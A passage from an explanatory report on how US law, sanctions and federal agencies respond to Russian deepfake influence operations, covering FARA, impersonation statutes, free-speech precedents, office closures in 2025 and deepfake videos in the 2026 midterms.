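The sanctions also came eight weeks after the election, too late to protect voters. They may be more useful later, because sanctioning someone allows the government to seize property they subsequently lease from American companies. Treasury's March 2024 sanctions allowed such seizures in the Doppelganger case six months later.

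### Indictments and foreign-agent registration

On the day it announced the Doppelganger seizure, the Justice Department charged two employees of Russian state media with sending almost $10 million to an online media company in Tennessee, according to the German Marshall Fund. The company had paid popular American commentators for videos. Prosecutors did not charge the commentators, several of whom said they had not known where the money came from.

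One of the charges was conspiracy to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938. FARA requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, company or other foreign principal to register with the Justice Department, report what they earn and label the material they distribute. A registered agent can legally publish Kremlin propaganda. Wilfully failing to register carries up to five years in prison. Section 951 of the federal criminal code separately punishes people who act in the country under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general.

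FARA is much more useful against a paid American go-between than against an operator in Moscow, who is unlikely to register or stand trial. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, and American courts do not normally try people who have never appeared. Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the three men accused of the $129 million voice-cloning fraud. An indictment can still keep Russian defendants from travelling to countries that might extradite them.

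Prosecutors also take a risk when they indict people they cannot arrest. In 2018 they charged 13 Russians and three companies over interference in the 2016 election. One of the companies, Concord Management, hired American lawyers, pleaded not guilty and demanded to see the government's evidence, but sent nobody to court whom a judge could jail. The Justice Department dropped the charges against it in March 2020, reasoning that a trial could expose sensitive methods and would punish nobody.

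Attorney General Pam Bondi narrowed the use of both laws in February 2025, on her first day in office. She limited criminal charges to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors", according to FARA.us, a website about the statute. She told the department's FARA lawyers to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance.

Bondi's order, read literally, might spare operations that put information into the country rather than take it out, according to King & Spalding's *Trump’s DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025). A Russian who secretly paid an American to post a deepfake of a governor would be running such an operation. Bondi wrote that she wanted to free resources for more pressing work and end "abuses of prosecutorial discretion". Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, called the change "an invitation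 to foreign actors to interfere in American affairs" in Responsible Statecraft's *Lobbyists win*.

The administration has not abandoned FARA altogether. In a September 2025 memorandum, the president told investigators to look for FARA violations by groups suspected of supporting domestic terrorism, a focus that has little to do with foreign deepfakes.

### The caller with Kuleba's face

Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2024. On September 19, his office received an email from someone who claimed to be Kuleba and asked for a Zoom call, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'Deepfake' caller posing as Ukraine's ex-foreign minister talks to US Senator*. The caller looked and sounded like Kuleba. But the caller then asked about the coming American election and whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, according to GZERO Media's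 *Ben Cardin's deepfake debacle*.

Cardin grew suspicious, ended the call and reported it to the State Department, where officials told him he had been talking to a deepfake. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cardin Target of Deepfake Impersonating Top Ukraine Official* (2024), he said he hung up as soon as the deception became clear. The questions about missiles suggest that he did not recognize it immediately.

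The Capitol Police confirmed the impersonation, and intelligence sources suspected Russia, China or Iran, according to Fox 5 DC's *Maryland Sen. Cardin targeted in deepfake Zoom call*. The three governments have quite different interests in Ukraine, so the suspicion did little to narrow down who was responsible. The authorities have not publicly identified the caller.

Even if the Kuleba impostor were identified, prosecutors would have trouble finding a charge. Section 912 covers only people who pose as American officials. Section 915, its counterpart for foreign officials, covers impersonation of diplomats and other officials accredited to the United States, and it requires an intent to defraud. Kuleba had never been accredited to the United States and had already left office. A wire fraud charge would probably fail too, as it would against a Rubio impostor who wanted only diplomatic information.

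The gap is odd because a fake foreign minister can do as much harm as a fake secretary of state. Congress could close it by extending section 915 to cover impostors who pose as any current or former foreign official when dealing with an American official.

Sanctions would be easier to use than prosecution. A 2021 executive order on harmful Russian activities covers malicious cyber operations and attempts to undermine American elections. Treasury might use it against a caller who worked for Moscow, but only if the intelligence agencies could identify the caller.

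### Who has free-speech rights

Korovin cannot argue that Treasury violated his freedom of speech. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that the government violated American groups' rights by requiring them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive federal money for fighting HIV abroad. The groups then asked the Court to protect their foreign affiliates as well, but it refused, 5–3, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020).

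Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. He warned that a different rule would hamper American military and intelligence operations abroad. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought the rule too absolute and believed the case was about the American groups' speech. Even a narrower rule would give a GRU contractor little protection.

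Americans, however, have a right to receive foreign propaganda. In the early 1960s the Post Office held back unsealed mail from abroad that officials considered "communist political propaganda" and delivered it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued after officials detained his copy of the *Peking Review*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the law without dissent. The justices reasoned that people would be afraid to tell the government they wanted such material, so the law burdened the addressee's own First Amendment rights.

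Together, the two decisions allow the government to act against a foreign speaker but make it much harder to keep Americans from reading what that speaker publishes. The Doppelganger seizure fits within these limits because it was based on payments and copied logos. An American could still publish the same article about Ukraine under another masthead. If the government had seized the sites for being pro-Russian, a reader could have cited *Lamont* to challenge the seizure.

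Congress put a similar limit in sanctions law. Under IEEPA, the president cannot block imports of "informational materials", including films and publications. Treasury can bar Americans from selling services to Korovin's centre, but not from watching its videos.

Labels on foreign material have fared better in court than bans. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a California state senator who wanted to show three Canadian films challenged FARA's classification of them as "political propaganda". The Supreme Court upheld the classification because it did not stop anyone from showing or watching the films.

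An American who shares a Russian fake has the same rights as one who shares a fake made in the United States. If Walz had sued people who reposted the video about him, he would have had to prove actual malice, and most of them could have said that they believed it. Merely agreeing with Moscow is legal, but sanctions law and FARA apply to an American who knowingly works for a sanctioned group or takes its money.

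American accounts are valuable to the people who design Russian influence operations because a clip that the government could act against when Russians spread it becomes protected speech once enough Americans have repeated it.

### The offices that closed

During 2025 the Trump administration closed or cut back four federal offices that tracked foreign influence:

- Bondi's February order disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The first Trump administration had created it after Russia's efforts in 2016, and its staff shared information with state officials and social media companies.
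- In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda.
- Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved its work to other offices.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states to protect elections, lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its staff.

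The government's main reason was free speech. Rubio said his department's office had been used to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans", but ASIS International reported that he gave no evidence. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called the office's predecessor "an un-American assault on free speech". Republicans made the same complaint about the intelligence center, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*.

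The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) gives the critics' reply that AI is making foreign campaigns harder to detect and that the government is better placed than anyone else to find them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that more than a dozen people at CISA who had monitored foreign disinformation in elections lost their posts. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked how a warning would now reach local election officials even if the spy agencies found something.

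The free-speech objection has some force when officials send platforms lists of posts to review, because once Americans have shared a Russian clip, any such list will include their posts. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over federal pressure on platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, leaving the constitutional question open.

The objection is much weaker against staff who trace servers and payments. Their work does not silence Americans, and sanctions and seizures depend on it. The government could have forbidden staff to contact platforms about individual posts while keeping the investigators.

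The cuts left the legal tools in place. The FBI's Philadelphia office, which investigated Doppelganger, can still act, as can Treasury's sanctions office, which listed Korovin. But both have fewer specialists elsewhere in government to help them identify whom to investigate or sanction.

### Before the 2026 midterms

Federal help to the states had shrunk by 2026. CISA told California in September 2025 that it would withdraw from a task force supporting county election offices, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). Paul Lux, a Republican election supervisor in Florida, said he had heard only "radio silence" from the agency in OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026). He knew of no Florida county that had recently received its services.

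The government continued some of its work. Gabbard put two officials jointly in charge of monitoring election threats, and her spokeswoman promised briefings "on par" with earlier election years, The Record reported. Eighty-five days before the election, CISA held a call with state officials and offered them physical and cybersecurity assessments on request, according to PBS. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency had not formed their usual joint election group when their new chief testified to the Senate, though both said they were still tracking foreign threats, according to KVIA.

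The spy agencies also kept finding Russian activity. On October 21, 2026, Warner and Representative Jim Himes told reporters about a classified report on Russian attempts to discredit candidates of either party who support Ukraine. They said they had seen no sign that Russia could tamper with voting itself. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the two also described more targeted Chinese efforts and better access to intelligence under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton.

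During the 2024 campaign, intelligence officials held regular public briefings and identified particular fakes as Russian. In 2026 the public learned much of what it knew from two Democratic lawmakers, academics and private research companies. Republican voters may be less likely to believe a warning from Democrats than one from government analysts.

A Russian network that researchers call Matryoshka posted AI videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes clips that used the logos of real news outlets, a tactic similar to that of the Doppelganger sites. But the network posted the clips on X, so there was no domain to seize. Some clips reached 200,000 views within an hour, then stopped gaining views and drew hardly any likes, which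 suggests that most of the views came from bots.

A network called Storm-1516 was more successful. On October 20, an account about a month old posted two videos with a baseless accusation against James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate. One showed a supposed former student confessing to the camera. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that fifteen apparent bots shared the post at once, and that about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One of those accounts had advertised for paid partnerships. The video had roughly 857,000 views within a day.

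By the next evening, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two large accounts had deleted their posts. Section 230 left X to decide whether to suspend accounts. X acted faster than any court could have, but copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

Researchers also attribute the 2024 videos accusing Walz to Storm-1516. If Treasury's sanctions concerned one of those videos, then the people behind it, or others using their methods, were active again less than two years later.

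Another video imitated a newscast to attack Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, a former Brown intern, who told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate* (2026) reports that CISA, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond to a request for comment.

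Press accounts of the midterm campaign describe fake celebrities, a fake accuser and a fake newscast, but no Russian video of a cloned American official. The same operations impersonated politicians in Europe in 2026, so they have the ability but may see little need. Talarico can deny saying what a clone of him says, but a stranger's accusation about something that supposedly happened years ago is harder for him to disprove.

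The Talarico video appeared two weeks before the election, within the 30 days covered by the Texas ban on election deepfakes. If the supposed student was a deepfake of a real person, whoever made the video may have committed a crime in Texas. But the ban applies to people who create a fake and have it published, so it would not cover an influencer who only shared it. Texas prosecutors also have no realistic way to bring the video's maker from Russia to Texas.
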